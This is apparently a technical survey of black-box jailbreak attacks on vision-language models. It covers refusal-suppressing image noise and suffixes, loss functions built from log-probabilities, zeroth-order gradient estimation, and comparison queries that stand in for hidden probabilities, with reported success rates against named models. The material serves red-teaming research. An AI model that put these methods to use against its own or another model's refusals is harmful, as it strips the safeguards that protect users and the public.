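# Black-box adversarial attacks on vision-language models, and whether suppressing refusals counts as red-teaming

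## The models, the attacker's access and the terms

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI model that takes images and text as input and writes text. People use VLMs to describe photographs, answer questions about charts and read scanned documents. Developers typically train these models to refuse requests for harmful material. An adversarial attack is a deliberate change to the input that makes the model misbehave. The attacks described here try to prevent refusals by adding faint noise to an image or a string of characters to the end of a request. In a black-box attack, the attacker does not have the model's weights, which are the numbers set during training. Some black-box attackers can still see the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words, and can use them to guide a search for noise or strings that work.

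### From pixels to vectors

In a typical VLM, a vision encoder turns the image into vectors (lists of numbers), a projector converts them into the format the language model uses, and the language model writes the reply. The language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each one. *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (2026) writes the input as a single sequence, [ṽ₁, …, ṽₙ, t₁, …, tₘ], where each ṽ is a projected image vector and each t is the vector of a text token. The language model applies the same layers to both kinds of vector.

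*Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes how Google's open model Gemma 3 processes an image. The encoder divides an image of 896 by 896 pixels into squares of 14 by 14 pixels, which gives a grid of 64 by 64, or 4,096 patches. Averaging neighbouring patches shrinks the grid to 16 by 16. After a linear projection, the image takes up as much of the prompt as 256 text tokens.

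This design matters to an attacker because an image allows very small changes. Making one pixel slightly brighter slightly shifts the vectors and the probabilities of the reply. With text, an attacker can only replace one token with another.

*An Introduction to Vision-Language Modeling* (Bordes, Pang and colleagues, 2024) explains that many developers build a VLM from existing parts because training one from scratch can take hundreds of processors or more. The developers of MiniGPT-4, an open VLM from 2023, trained only its projection layer, using four processors for about ten hours. Its language model, Vicuna, kept the refusal behaviour it had learned from text. Other developers now release models they describe as "natively multimodal", rather than as a language model with a vision encoder added later.

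### Refusal training and log-probabilities

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. A log-probability is the natural logarithm of one of these probabilities. A probability of 0.9 has a log-probability of about −0.11, and a probability of 0.01 has a log-probability of about −4.61. The closer a token's log-probability is to zero, the more likely the token is.

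Logarithms are convenient because the probabilities of successive tokens multiply, while their logarithms add:

log p(y | x) = log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + …

Here x is the input and y₁, y₂ and so on are the tokens of the reply. Suppose a VLM receives a photograph of a banana, gives "It" a probability of 0.9 as the first word and then gives "is" a probability of 0.5. The two words together have a probability of 0.45 and a log-probability of about −0.80.

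Refusal training changes these probabilities. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example replies, including refusals. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies, a reward signal scores them, and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes the traditional goal as a boundary, with the model either complying fully or refusing outright.

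Much of the effect of safety training is on the first few words of a reply. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave 330 harmful instructions to Llama-2-7B-Chat, a 2023 model. The model opened with phrases such as "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases. They also tested the base version, which had no safety training, and it gave harmful answers 68.6% of the time. When they forced the base model's replies to begin with a refusal phrase, that rate fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. If safety behaviour depends this much on a few opening tokens, an attacker who makes those tokens unlikely may change the rest of the reply.

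This may not be true of every model. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes current models this way, but it cites the 2024 work for the claim. Its own training method moves the effect to a written assessment that comes before an explicit decision, so a tester should first check where a given model's refusals begin.

### Why safety training on text may not cover images

Older VLMs were much less safe with images than with text. Xu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Modal Safety Mechanism Transfer in Large Vision-Language Models*, paired 20,531 toxic images with machine-written captions and asked three models to describe the toxic content. For pictures of guns, Qwen-VL-Chat avoided a toxic reply 86.9% of the time when given the caption, but 5.7% when given the image. Xu and colleagues point out that the vision-language training included few toxic examples and no separate safety stage, so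 the models' safety came mostly from text. The comparison is not perfectly even, because a caption can name the object, while the model has to recognise it in an image.

Zou, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs*, looked for the cause inside two models of the same generation, LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4. They trained simple classifiers to tell safe requests from unsafe ones using the models' internal values. The classifiers were about 90% accurate on text requests and about 65% accurate on requests with images. A classifier trained only on text labelled about 70% of the unsafe image requests as safe.

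The effect of images on refusals varies more among newer models. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, measured refusals in ten VLMs with and without images. When the text was plainly harmful, five of the ten refused more than 90% of the time whatever the image. Adding a harmful image lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's refusal rate from 90.7% to 76.9%, but a blank image raised Qwen3-VL-2B's from 85.6% to 95.6%. The warning in *Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap* (2025) that blank or irrelevant images can trigger harmful replies therefore applies only to some models, since in others such images make refusal more likely.

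The larger weakness appears when the text prompt is neutral and only the picture is harmful. Li and colleagues found refusal rates from 10% to 93% in that condition, depending on the model. The rates rose to between about 62% and 100% when the picture contained the harmful request as written text, so refusals seem to depend on words, including words inside an image.

VLMs can misjudge an unsafe request even when they recognize the hazard. Dehghan Tarzjani, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost*, collected 78 cases in which one of three VLMs judged an unsafe image-and-request pair to be safe. In 61 of them, the model correctly answered a factual question about the hazard. Safety learned from text does carry over to requests with images, but unreliably. *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (2026) strengthened the internal pattern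 that accompanies refusals of text while models processed image requests. This increased refusals of unsafe requests, but also of safe ones.

### What the attacker can see

The attacker's access determines which searches are possible. In the table, "gradient" means a list that gives, for each input value, how much the output would change if that value rose slightly.

| Access | What the attacker sees | What the attacker can compute |
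|---|---|---|
| White-box | Weights, architecture, internal values and output | The exact gradient for every pixel at once |
| Probability | Reply text and the log-probabilities of some or all tokens | A numerical score for each query, and an estimated gradient from many queries |
| Text-only | Reply text | Whether each reply is a refusal, and a refusal rate from repeated tries |

Black-box access covers both attackers who see the model's output probabilities and attackers who see only its text, and surveys often do not separate the two. *A Survey of Safety on Large Vision-Language Models* (Ye, Rong and colleagues, 2025) defines black-box access as knowing only the model's inputs and outputs, but does not specify whether the outputs include probabilities.

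Access to token probabilities makes small changes in the refusal rate much easier to detect. Suppose a change to an image raises the chance of a non-refusing reply from 1% to 3%. An attacker with probability access can detect this with one query before the change and one after, if the returned tokens include the relevant ones. An attacker who sees only text and samples 100 replies each time would expect one non-refusal before the change and three after, a difference that chance could easily produce.

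If a provider returns probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, the attacker learns only an upper limit on the probability of any other token. Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues told their models to answer "Yes" or "No" and compared the scores of those two tokens. In most of the models, the two tokens together held at least 99.7% of the probability. In Muse-Glimmer-30B, they could hold as little as 42%, so a score based on them can leave out more than half of the probability.

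"Black-box" covers two kinds of attack. In the first, the attacker sends many candidate images or strings to the target model and uses its responses to guide the search. In the second, the attacker builds the attack on a surrogate model, an open model whose gradients are available, and then tries it on the target. This works only if the attack transfers, meaning that it succeeds on a model it was not built on.

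Papers disagree on what to call direct searches and surrogate attacks. *Against The Achilles' Heel* (Lin, Mu and colleagues, 2024) classes both as black-box, while Ye and colleagues place surrogate models in a middle category, "gray-box", in which the attacker knows the target's architecture. To judge a report, a reader needs to know how many queries the attacker sent to the target, whether they returned probabilities, and whether the attacker had the weights of any model. A direct search may need thousands of queries, which a provider can notice or limit. A surrogate attack may need only one, but it could fail simply because the surrogate was a poor match for the target.

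### Noise budgets, suffixes and universal attacks

The noise budget, written ε, is the largest change the attacker may make to any pixel value. Pixel values usually run from 0 to 255, and the budget is given as a fraction of that range. With a budget of 16/255, a pixel value of 100 can become anything from 84 to 116. A value of 250 can fall to 234 but cannot rise above 255.

The budget does not limit how many pixels change, so the attacker may alter all 150,528 values in a 224 by 224 colour image. Some papers instead report an ℓ₂ distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which cannot be compared directly with a per-pixel budget. A small budget matters less when attackers upload the image to their own chat session, because they have no need to hide the noise. They may need to hide it if they plant the image for someone else to upload.

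An adversarial suffix is a string, found by a search, that the attacker adds to the end of a request. It often looks like nonsense. A jailbreak prompt is human-readable wording around the request, such as a fictional setting, that a person can write without a search. When an attacker combines a jailbreak prompt with noise or a suffix, it is hard to tell which of them worked.

A universal attack is one image or suffix meant to work on many requests, including requests not used to build it. An image that works only on the request used to build it is a narrower attack, even if it works every time.

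### The white-box image attacks of 2023

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, attacked MiniGPT-4, LLaVA and LLaMA Adapter, small open VLMs that are now several generations old. They used projected gradient descent, which changes every pixel in the direction that makes a chosen reply more likely, pulls back any pixel that has left the allowed range, and repeats. Starting from random pixels, they made the models produce a chosen toxic phrase in every case, within 500 steps. Text attacks available then succeeded against Vicuna at most 8% of the time. To find out whether the model or the search method explained that low rate, they built test cases on GPT-2, an older model, for which they already knew a working string. The better text method still missed in nearly 90% of these cases, so its failures were weak evidence of safety.

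Qi, Henderson and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*, sought a universal attack by optimising one image to make 66 derogatory sentences more likely, then pairing it with 40 harmful instructions. With pixel changes limited to 16/255, the image raised MiniGPT-4's rate of harmful answers, compared with an ordinary image, from 26.2% to 61.5% for attacks on identity groups, but only from 48.9% to 58.9% for disinformation. A comparable text search took about 12 times the computation and did worse overall. Results like these made gradients look necessary. One backward pass through the model gives the gradient for all 150,528 values of a small image, whereas testing each value separately would take more than 150,000 queries for a single step. An attacker without the weights therefore seemed to have little choice but to use a surrogate model.

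### What a missing refusal shows

A search that makes refusals rare shows that some input can switch off a safeguard, but it may not show that the system helps anyone do harm. Carlini and colleagues described one harmful answer they elicited as "rather poor advice". They attributed this to the model's limited ability and added that a better model might give more useful answers.

With newer training methods, a missing refusal is weaker evidence of a harmful answer. Yuan and colleagues describe how OpenAI trained GPT-5 with a reward that multiplies a helpfulness score by a safety score. The model can earn a high reward by answering a risky question in general terms and leaving out the details that would help someone cause harm. A test that only looks for refusal phrases would count that answer as a successful attack.

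Some testers see the refusal as a safeguard the developer put in place, so they count any input that removes it as a security finding, whatever the model writes next. Others hold that red-teaming, the deliberate probing of a system for harmful behaviour, has to produce harmful behaviour before there is anything to report. If an input suppresses the refusal but the model writes nothing harmful, only the first group would report it.

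## Turning output probabilities into a score to search on

However a tester interprets a missing refusal, the search for noise or a suffix needs a score, which is a number that rises as a refusal becomes less likely. Many papers instead search for inputs that lower the loss, which is the score with its sign reversed.

Suppose a VLM refuses a request, and the probability that its reply begins with "Sure" is 0.02. The attacker alters some pixels and the probability rises to 0.05, so the log-probability goes from −3.91 to −3.00. The visible reply is the same refusal both times, because a word that begins a refusal is still far more likely. An attacker who sees only text therefore has no reason to prefer the second image, but one who sees the probabilities keeps it. Three more gains of the same size in log-probability would bring the probability of "Sure" to 0.78. Random search needs only this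 score, since it tries a random change and keeps it if the score rises.

### Four scores

In the formulas below, x′ is the whole input after the attacker has changed it: the image, the request and any suffix. The simplest score is the log-probability of one agreeing word, a, at the start of the reply:

S_first(x′) = log p(a | x′)

Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024), in *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, used this score to search for suffixes against text models. They usually targeted the word "Sure", and other agreeing words worked no better. Scoring the first word is reasonable for many VLMs too, because *Overloading Large Vision-Language Models for Jailbreaking* (2026) describes most refusals as starting with "I", while unsafe answers often start with other words, such as "To". A model can therefore comply without writing "Sure", and this score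 would miss it.

A second score uses a fixed opening phrase of k tokens:

S_phrase(x′) = log p(y₁ | x′) + log p(y₂ | x′, y₁) + … + log p(yₖ | x′, y₁, …, yₖ₋₁)

This score is high only if the model is likely to write the whole phrase. Suppose the phrase has three words, with probabilities of 0.05, 0.9 and 0.8. Their log-probabilities sum to −3.32, and the first word accounts for −3.00 of that. Once a model has begun to agree, the rest of a stock phrase usually has a high probability, so the longer target may add little.

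The phrase score is also harder to compute with black-box access, because each term after the first depends on the model having already written the earlier words. If the reply begins with "I", a list of alternatives shows how likely "Sure" was in that position, but not how likely "here" would have been after "Sure". White-box attackers do not have this problem because they can run the model on any text.

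A third score uses a small set of m harmful texts instead of an agreeing phrase:

S_set(x′) = (1/m) × [log p(y⁽¹⁾ | x′) + … + log p(y⁽ᵐ⁾ | x′)]

A score based on the probability of a fixed harmful text rises when the model becomes more inclined to write that kind of text, whatever the request. Qi, Henderson and colleagues used such a score to build their universal image. The image had a stronger effect on topics close to the chosen texts, which suggests that the choice of texts matters. *Jailbreak Connectivity* (2026) extends the score from a fixed text to a distribution of harmful outputs, so that one image can work on many requests.

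The fourth score is the gap between agreeing and refusing tokens. If A is a list of agreeing first tokens and R a list of refusing ones, then:

S_gap(x′) = log p(A | x′) − log p(R | x′)

Here p(A | x′) is the total probability of the tokens in A, and p(R | x′) is the total for R. The gap can fall while the first-token score rises. Suppose agreement rises from 0.02 to 0.03 and refusal from 0.50 to 0.90, both at the expense of words on neither list. The first-token score improves from −3.91 to −3.51, but the gap worsens from −3.22 to −3.40. The gap can also rise without the model becoming more likely to agree, which is a weakness. If noise makes the model start talking about something else, refusal might fall from 0.95 to 0.10 while agreement stays at 0.02, and the gap would rise from −3.86 to −1.61.

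The gap also depends on whether the lists are complete. *Why Jailbreaks Succeed in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that LLaDA, a diffusion model that fills in a whole reply over several passes instead of writing from left to right, refused 73% of a set of prompts in Chinese, while a check for English refusal tokens returned zero. The paper suggests building the lists from the model's own behaviour. The tester ranks tokens by their average first-step probability, separately for 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts, discards those in both rankings, and keeps the top ten of each. The resulting refusal lists included "'t" and "'m", the ends of words such as "can't" and "I'm", which a person might not think of. An attacker who uses a hand-written list risks finding an input that makes the model refuse in words the list omits.

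### Averaging over requests

For a universal attack, the attacker averages the score over n requests:

S_univ = (1/n) × [S(x′₁) + … + S(x′ₙ)]

Each x′ᵢ combines a different request with the same image or suffix, and the average score can hide large differences between requests. Suppose one image has first-token scores of −1, −1 and −10 on three requests, and another has −4 on all three. Both average −4. With the first image, the model would begin with the agreeing word about 37% of the time on two of the requests and almost never on the third. With the second, it would do so less than 2% of the time on each. In 100 sampled replies to each request, the model would give about 74 agreeing openings in total with the first image and five or six with the second.

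Averaging the probabilities would separate the two images, which would score 0.245 and 0.018, but the average would barely change with progress on the hardest request. Raising that request's log probability from −10 to −7 multiplies its probability by 20 but adds only 0.0003 to the average probability. The same change raises the average log probability by 1, which helps a search that is still far from succeeding. A tester can search on the average log probability, but should report the score for each request, especially the lowest.

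The meaning of a "universal" image also depends on what the attacker averages over. *VisInject* (2026) uses the term for an image made by averaging over different phrasings of a user's question, always with the same target phrase, using two to four surrogate models. Producing one fixed phrase however the user words the question is a different result from stopping refusals of many harmful requests.

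### When a high score does not mean a harmful answer

All four scores measure something easier than the attacker's real goal. Andriushchenko and colleagues saw the difference when they varied the suffix length on Gemma-7B, an open text model from 2024. For each length, they ran a short, 1,000-step search and recorded the average log-probability of "Sure" and the share of replies that a judge model counted as harmful. A suffix of 25 tokens did best. Longer suffixes had worse scores on average, even though they gave the search more tokens to change.

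With very long suffixes, such as those of 60 tokens, the model also often answered an unrelated request, so a reply could open with "Sure" without being harmful. The 60-token run had the lowest success rate, although it did not have the lowest log-probability for "Sure". This result comes from one older model, but it shows why a tester cannot rank attacks by their scores alone.

*Jailbreaking as a Reward Misspecification Problem* (Xie, Gao and colleagues, 2024) found a similar limit with full target replies. It compared successful and failed suffixes against Vicuna-13B, an open text model from 2023. Attacks usually failed when the target reply was very unlikely, but the score did not separate successes from failures when the reply was likely. An attack counted as successful if the model's reply contained none of the usual refusal words, so even avoiding those words was hard to predict from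 the score.

Their alternative compares a harmless reply, y⁺, with a harmful one, y⁻, and corrects both for how likely they were under a reference model, typically the version before safety training:

ReGap = [log p(y⁺ | x′) − log p_ref(y⁺ | x′)] − [log p(y⁻ | x′) − log p_ref(y⁻ | x′)]

The correction removes much of the effect of length and wording, since an unusual sentence is unlikely under both models. A value near or below zero means safety training no longer favours the harmless reply. On Vicuna-13B, Xie and colleagues found that this measure separated successes from failures better than the target reply's likelihood did. They also tested it on five models with a planted trigger, a string that makes the model behave harmfully. The value was negative for about 20% of prompts without a trigger and nearly 99% of those with the right one. That test was easy because they had drawn the harmful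 replies from the same model with the trigger present. The method also needs the weights of a reference model and the target's log-probabilities for entire replies, which is more than many black-box attackers have.

Image attacks can drift away from the goal in the same way. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes an attack with a setting that spreads the target over related tokens. A moderate value made "1" more likely as the first token, which can still lead to a harmful answer because it starts a numbered list. Too high a value raised the probability of tokens that were easy to make likely but unrelated to the request. *GPO-V* (2026) reports that in diffusion VLMs, even replies that begin with words such as "Sure" or "Okay" can turn into refusals.

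A more direct objective is expected harmfulness. Let ψ(y) be the harmfulness of a reply y, as a graded judge scores it, with zero for a harmless reply. Then:

H(x′) = Σ p(y | x′) ψ(y)

The sum runs over all possible replies. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Expected Harmfulness to Likelihood*, worked out how this objective relates to the likelihood of a chosen text. The gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm. Applying this to each term and dividing by H gives:

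∇ log H(x′) = Σ π(y) ∇ log p(y | x′), where π(y) = p(y | x′) ψ(y) / H(x′)

Raising the likelihood of target texts therefore moves the input in the right direction if the attacker draws those texts from π, which favours replies that are both harmful and likely. Suppose a model refuses with probability 0.90, gives a vague answer with probability 0.08 and a detailed one with probability 0.02, and the judge scores these 0, 0.1 and 1. The expected score H is then 0.028, and the weights under π are about 71% for the detailed answer, 29% for the vague one and zero for the refusal. The phrase score for "Sure, here is" is the same whichever answer follows. Targets drawn from π give the right direction only for the current input, so the attacker has to choose new ones as the search goes on.

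The attacker first has to find some harmful replies. If the judge scores all 100 sampled replies zero, the estimated gradient is also zero. Xu, Wang and colleagues addressed this by inserting the target text into the model's own sampled replies, favouring places where the model already came close to writing it. On AgentHarm, a test of whether AI agents carry out harmful tasks, their attack succeeded 75% of the time against Llama-3.1-8B, about 13 percentage points more than the best earlier method they tried. On a second model, both methods succeeded about 99% of the time. These were white-box attacks on text agents, and the target was the name of a tool the agent should use. It is less clear how well the method would work when success depends on the quality of a long answer.

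An attacker can also leave the target open. He, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Break the Brake, Not the Wheel*, looked at the entropy of each token, a measure of how undecided the model is:

entropy = −Σ p(v) log p(v)

The sum runs over every token v that could come next. Two tokens with a probability of 0.5 each give an entropy of 0.69, while probabilities of 0.98 and 0.02 give about 0.10. He et al. found that VLM refusals concentrate at high-entropy tokens, where non-refusing words already had substantial probability before the attack. Their attack uses gradients to raise the entropy at these points and holds the other tokens steady so the text stays readable. It achieved competitive success rates on three VLMs.

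This finding helps explain why faint noise can remove a refusal, since the model may have been close to giving another reply. But raising entropy only makes the choice more random, and does not favour a harmful answer over a useless one. *High-Entropy Tokens as Multimodal Failure Points in Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports a related pattern in open VLMs, where the high-entropy tokens, about 20% of the total, had a disproportionate influence on attacks. A score based on the first word will miss the deciding token if it comes later in the reply.

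### Missing and noisy probabilities

Even a well-chosen score is limited by which probabilities the provider returns. The OpenAI models that Andriushchenko and colleagues attacked returned log-probabilities for only the 20 most likely tokens. An attacker trying to make "Sure" more likely therefore can't use its probability to rank inputs until it enters that list.

Andriushchenko and colleagues did not consider this a serious obstacle, because the wording of the prompt could usually bring the target word into the top 20. But if the score becomes readable only after the attacker adds a jailbreak prompt, the attack depends on that prompt as well as on the noise or suffix. A gap score can also be incomplete, because some of the agreeing or refusing tokens may be missing from the list.

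They had more trouble with noise in the returned values. When they sent GPT-4 Turbo the same query 1,000 times, with the sampling temperature at zero and a fixed random seed, the log-probabilities for the first token still varied. Random search may then keep a change that did nothing or reject one that helped. Even so, combining a jailbreak prompt with random search and a suffix from an easier request succeeded on 96% of requests to GPT-4 Turbo, compared with 28% for the prompt alone.

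Small improvements take many queries to detect when the scores are noisy. Suppose identical queries give log-probabilities with a standard deviation of 0.3, and a change to the image improves the true value by 0.1. The attacker would need about 72 readings before the change and 72 after to make the improvement twice the standard error of the difference. A gain of 0.9, such as a rise in probability from 0.02 to 0.05, would meet that threshold with one reading before and one after.

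Keeping the best of many noisy readings also inflates the recorded score, because the winning input is likely to have had a lucky reading. Testers should measure both the final input and the unmodified input again with fresh queries.

### Which providers return log-probabilities

Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own hardware can read the probability of every token, but the provider of a hosted model decides whether to return these probabilities. According to Andriushchenko and colleagues, OpenAI's API began returning log-probabilities in December 2023, and the researchers used them with GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o. Anthropic did not return them for its Claude models.

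Zhang, Ding and colleagues (October 2025) found a similar division in *Black-box Optimization of LLM Outputs by Asking for Directions*. They could use log-probabilities in attacks on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 mini, but not on any Claude model, and described such scores as rarely available in practice. Neither account covers the leading models of late 2026, so a search that was possible on GPT-4o may not be possible on its successors.

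Providers also change what they return. Two attacks from 2024 relied on a setting in OpenAI's interface that influenced the returned log-probabilities, and both stopped working when OpenAI changed how the setting worked. A test report should therefore give the exact model version, the interface, the date and the number of alternatives returned for each token. Without these details, readers cannot tell whether the search is repeatable.

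### Comparing two inputs in words

When a provider hides the probabilities, an attacker can ask the model for a judgement instead. Zhang and colleagues first showed Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an open VLM, a series of increasingly altered pictures of a dog and asked how confident it was, from 1 to 100, that each picture contained a dog. The answers were nearly always 0, 5 or 95, which is too coarse to reveal small improvements.

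Comparisons worked better. The attacker gives the model the current input and a slightly changed one, and asks which is closer to the attacker's goal. If the model chooses the new one, the search continues from there. Because Qwen's weights are public, Zhang and colleagues could check its choices against its internal scores. The model wrongly chose the new picture only when the two were nearly equal. It more often rejected a better picture, but this only slows the search.

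They tested the method by trying to make VLMs misidentify what was in 57 photographs. With a noise budget of 32/255 and up to 1,000 queries, it succeeded on between 5% and 51% of the photographs, depending on the model. Starting from noise built on open surrogate models usually helped. On Claude Opus 4, the surrogate noise alone succeeded 31.6% of the time and comparisons alone 26.3%, but the two together succeeded 64.9% of the time.

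For jailbreaks, they searched for text suffixes on 50 harmful requests, with a limit of 200 queries for each. Two judge models decided whether the answers were harmful.

| Model | Before the search | Search with log-probabilities | Search with comparisons | Mean queries for comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8% | 100% | 100% | 32.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0% | 100% | 100% | 15.2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 54% | 100% | 100% | 6.1 |
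| GPT-4.1 mini | 28% | 56% | 98% | 4.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0% | Not available | 100% | 12.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | Not available | 40% | 79.3 |

Zhang and colleagues write that comparisons reached at least 98% on every model, but they report 40% for Claude Sonnet 4. The searches began from suffixes that Andriushchenko and colleagues had designed for particular models. On GPT-4.1 mini, the search averaged about five queries, which left few chances to improve on its starting point, so the comparisons may explain only part of the success.

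The result for GPT-4.1 mini is still surprising, because an attacker with less information did better. Zhang and colleagues suggest that pushing directly for an agreeing first word may trigger the model's defences, while a request to compare two prompts looks harmless, but they did not test this explanation separately. In another experiment, they hid instructions in documents and tried to make a model act on them. The two kinds of access gave similar results. On GPT-4o, the attack succeeded 76.8% of the time with log-probabilities and 75.0% with comparisons.

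They also conclude that more capable models are easier to attack this way because they make better comparisons. The image results for Qwen support this: success rose from 5.3% on the smallest model to 47.4% on the largest. The support elsewhere is weaker. Results for the two Llama models differed by a single photograph, and Claude Haiku 3.5 was easier to attack than the more capable Claude Opus 4. Claude Sonnet 4 also resisted the suffixes much better than Claude Sonnet 3.5.

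Some models gave no usable comparisons. The smallest Qwen model always chose the first picture, even when Zhang and colleagues swapped the order. A tester can detect this problem by asking each question in both orders. GPT-4o mini refused to compare jailbreak prompts. Providers could train models to refuse such comparisons, or look for long series of nearly identical queries, though Zhang and colleagues warn that these defences could interfere with legitimate uses.

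Their image attacks aimed to cause misidentification, and their jailbreaks used only text, so the experiments do not show whether comparisons can guide a search for image noise that stops a VLM from refusing.

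## Searching for image noise without gradients

An attacker with probability access can read the score of any image, but not the gradient, which a white-box attacker uses to decide how to change each pixel. The attacker can still estimate the gradient by changing the image slightly and measuring how the score changes. Researchers call this zeroth-order optimisation because it uses only a function's values, not its derivatives. The formulas below use the loss, L, which the attacker wants to lower.

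### The two-point estimate

The simplest method tests one pixel value at a time. The attacker raises the value slightly and queries the model, lowers it slightly and queries again, then estimates the slope by dividing the difference in loss by the distance between the two values. *Don't Search for a Search Method* (2021) describes how ZOO, a 2017 attack on image classifiers, used this method. A 224 by 224 colour image has 150,528 values, so estimating one complete gradient would take 301,056 queries.

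The two-point estimate changes every value at once. The attacker draws a random direction u, which is a list with one number for each pixel value, and queries the model at x + hu and x − hu, where h is a small step. If h is small enough, then:

L(x + hu) ≈ L(x) + h(g·u) + ½h²c

L(x − hu) ≈ L(x) − h(g·u) + ½h²c

Here g is the true gradient and c is the curvature of the loss along u. The term g·u, which stands for g₁u₁ + g₂u₂ + …, is the slope of the loss along u. Subtracting the second line from the first removes L(x) and the curvature and leaves 2h(g·u). The estimate is therefore:

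ĝ = [L(x + hu) − L(x − hu)] / (2h) × u ≈ (g·u) u

The gradient estimate is the random direction u multiplied by the slope the attacker measured along it. A single estimate is mostly wrong, but the errors cancel when many estimates are averaged. For pixel value i, where gᵢ is the true gradient, the estimate equals gᵢuᵢ² plus uᵢ times the contributions of all the other values to the slope. If the components of u are independent, with a mean of zero and a mean square of 1, the first part averages gᵢ and the rest averages zero.

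Simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA), described in *An Overview of the Simultaneous Perturbation Method for Efficient Optimization* (Spall, 1998), is a closely related method that divides the slope by each component of u instead of multiplying. If every component is +1 or −1, the two calculations give the same answer. One early use was to locate buried objects from electrical measurements at the surface. SPSA took about four minutes on a 1990s computer, and Spall estimates that changing one variable at a time would have taken six to seven hours.

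### One step on two pixels

Take an image with only two pixel values, x₁ and x₂, and suppose the loss is:

L = (x₁ − 3)² + 2(x₂ − 1)²

The loss is 9 at the current image, (2, 3). The gradient there is (−2, 8), so the loss falls if the first value rises or the second falls. The attacker can't calculate this gradient without knowing the formula, so it draws u = (1, 1) and sets h = 0.1. The loss is 9.63 at (2.1, 3.1) and 8.43 at (1.9, 2.9). Dividing the difference of 1.20 by 0.2 gives a slope of 6 along u, so the gradient estimate is (6, 6), which has the correct sign for the second value but not the first.

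With u = (1, −1), the two losses would be 8.03 and 10.03, giving a slope of −10 and an estimate of (−10, 10). The average of the two estimates is (−2, 8), the true gradient. Two well-chosen directions are enough to recover the gradient for two pixel values, but an attacker with 150,528 values has to act on far less complete information.

The attacker could now subtract a small multiple of the estimate from the image, but many attacks use only the sign of each component. They move every pixel value by the same amount, α, in the direction that should lower the loss, so the size of the move does not depend on how steep the slope is. With α = 0.5 and the first estimate, (6, 6), both values fall by 0.5 and the image becomes (1.5, 2.5). The loss drops from 9 to 6.75, even though the first value moved the wrong way.

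The last part of the step, called projection, brings the image back within the noise budget. Suppose no value may end up more than 0.8 from where it started. From (1.5, 2.5), the direction (1, −1) gives a slope of −9 and a gradient estimate of (−9, 9), so the attacker raises the first value to 2.0 and lowers the second to 2.0. The lowest the second value may go is 2.2, so the attacker raises it back to 2.2. The loss is now 3.88.

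When every entry of u is +1 or −1, a sign step moves the image along either u or −u, and the two queries only determine which.

### The cost of having many pixels

The usefulness of a random direction u depends on the cosine of the angle between it and the true gradient. A cosine of 1 means they point the same way, and a cosine of 0 means that moving along u doesn't change the loss. If u has length 1, its d squared components add up to 1, where d is the number of pixel values. No direction is favoured, so the squared component along the gradient averages 1/d. The root-mean-square cosine is therefore 1/√d, which is 0.71 for two pixel values and about 0.0026 for 150,528.

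If the loss is equally sensitive to every value in a 224 by 224 image, a sign step in the better of the two directions moves about 75,419 values the right way on average, only 155 more than half. A white-box attacker would move all 150,528 the right way and, for small steps, lower the loss about 486 times as much. Averaging many directions before each step improves the estimate slowly. The attacker would need about 50,000 directions, or 100,000 queries, for a single step whose cosine with the true gradient is 0.5.

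Spall points out that using two queries per step reduces the total number of queries only if the number of steps does not grow enough to cancel the saving. Under fairly general conditions, SPSA needs no more steps than the method that changes one variable at a time, but this result describes very long runs, and Spall warns that shorter ones may behave differently. The error can also shrink faster with exact gradients, in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of steps, so halving it takes four times as many steps. With estimated gradients, the error usually shrinks in inverse proportion to the cube root, so halving it takes eight times as many.

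Harmless uses of the same method run into the same problem. In *ZIP*, Park, Jeong and colleagues (2025) tuned prompts for CLIP, a model that matches images with text, by adjusting 1, 8 or 64 trainable vectors. A moderate number of vectors improved the results when they used exact gradients, but adding vectors under zeroth-order optimisation made training slower and less accurate. They therefore described the whole prompt with only 417 adjustable numbers, and worked within a limit of 5,000 queries.

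In *Robust Adaptation of Foundation Models with Black-Box Visual Prompting*, Seo and colleagues (2024) looked for a pattern to add to each picture that would help a vision model classify it. Earlier work had adjusted about 69,000 pixel values directly. Seo and colleagues instead trained a small network to draw the pattern, which left about 9,000 numbers to adjust, or 1,000 in a later version. They still found that SPSA needed many queries in practice.

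### Searching one patch at a time

*Zer0-Jack* (Chen, Wang and Wei, 2024) searches an image's pixels one patch at a time. It divides a 224 by 224 image into 49 patches of 32 by 32 pixels, each with 3,072 values. For each patch, it draws a random direction, queries the model on both sides and updates the patch before moving to the next. One pass through the image takes 98 queries. The loss is based on the probability that the reply opens with a fixed agreeing phrase. These figures come from a later revision of the paper.

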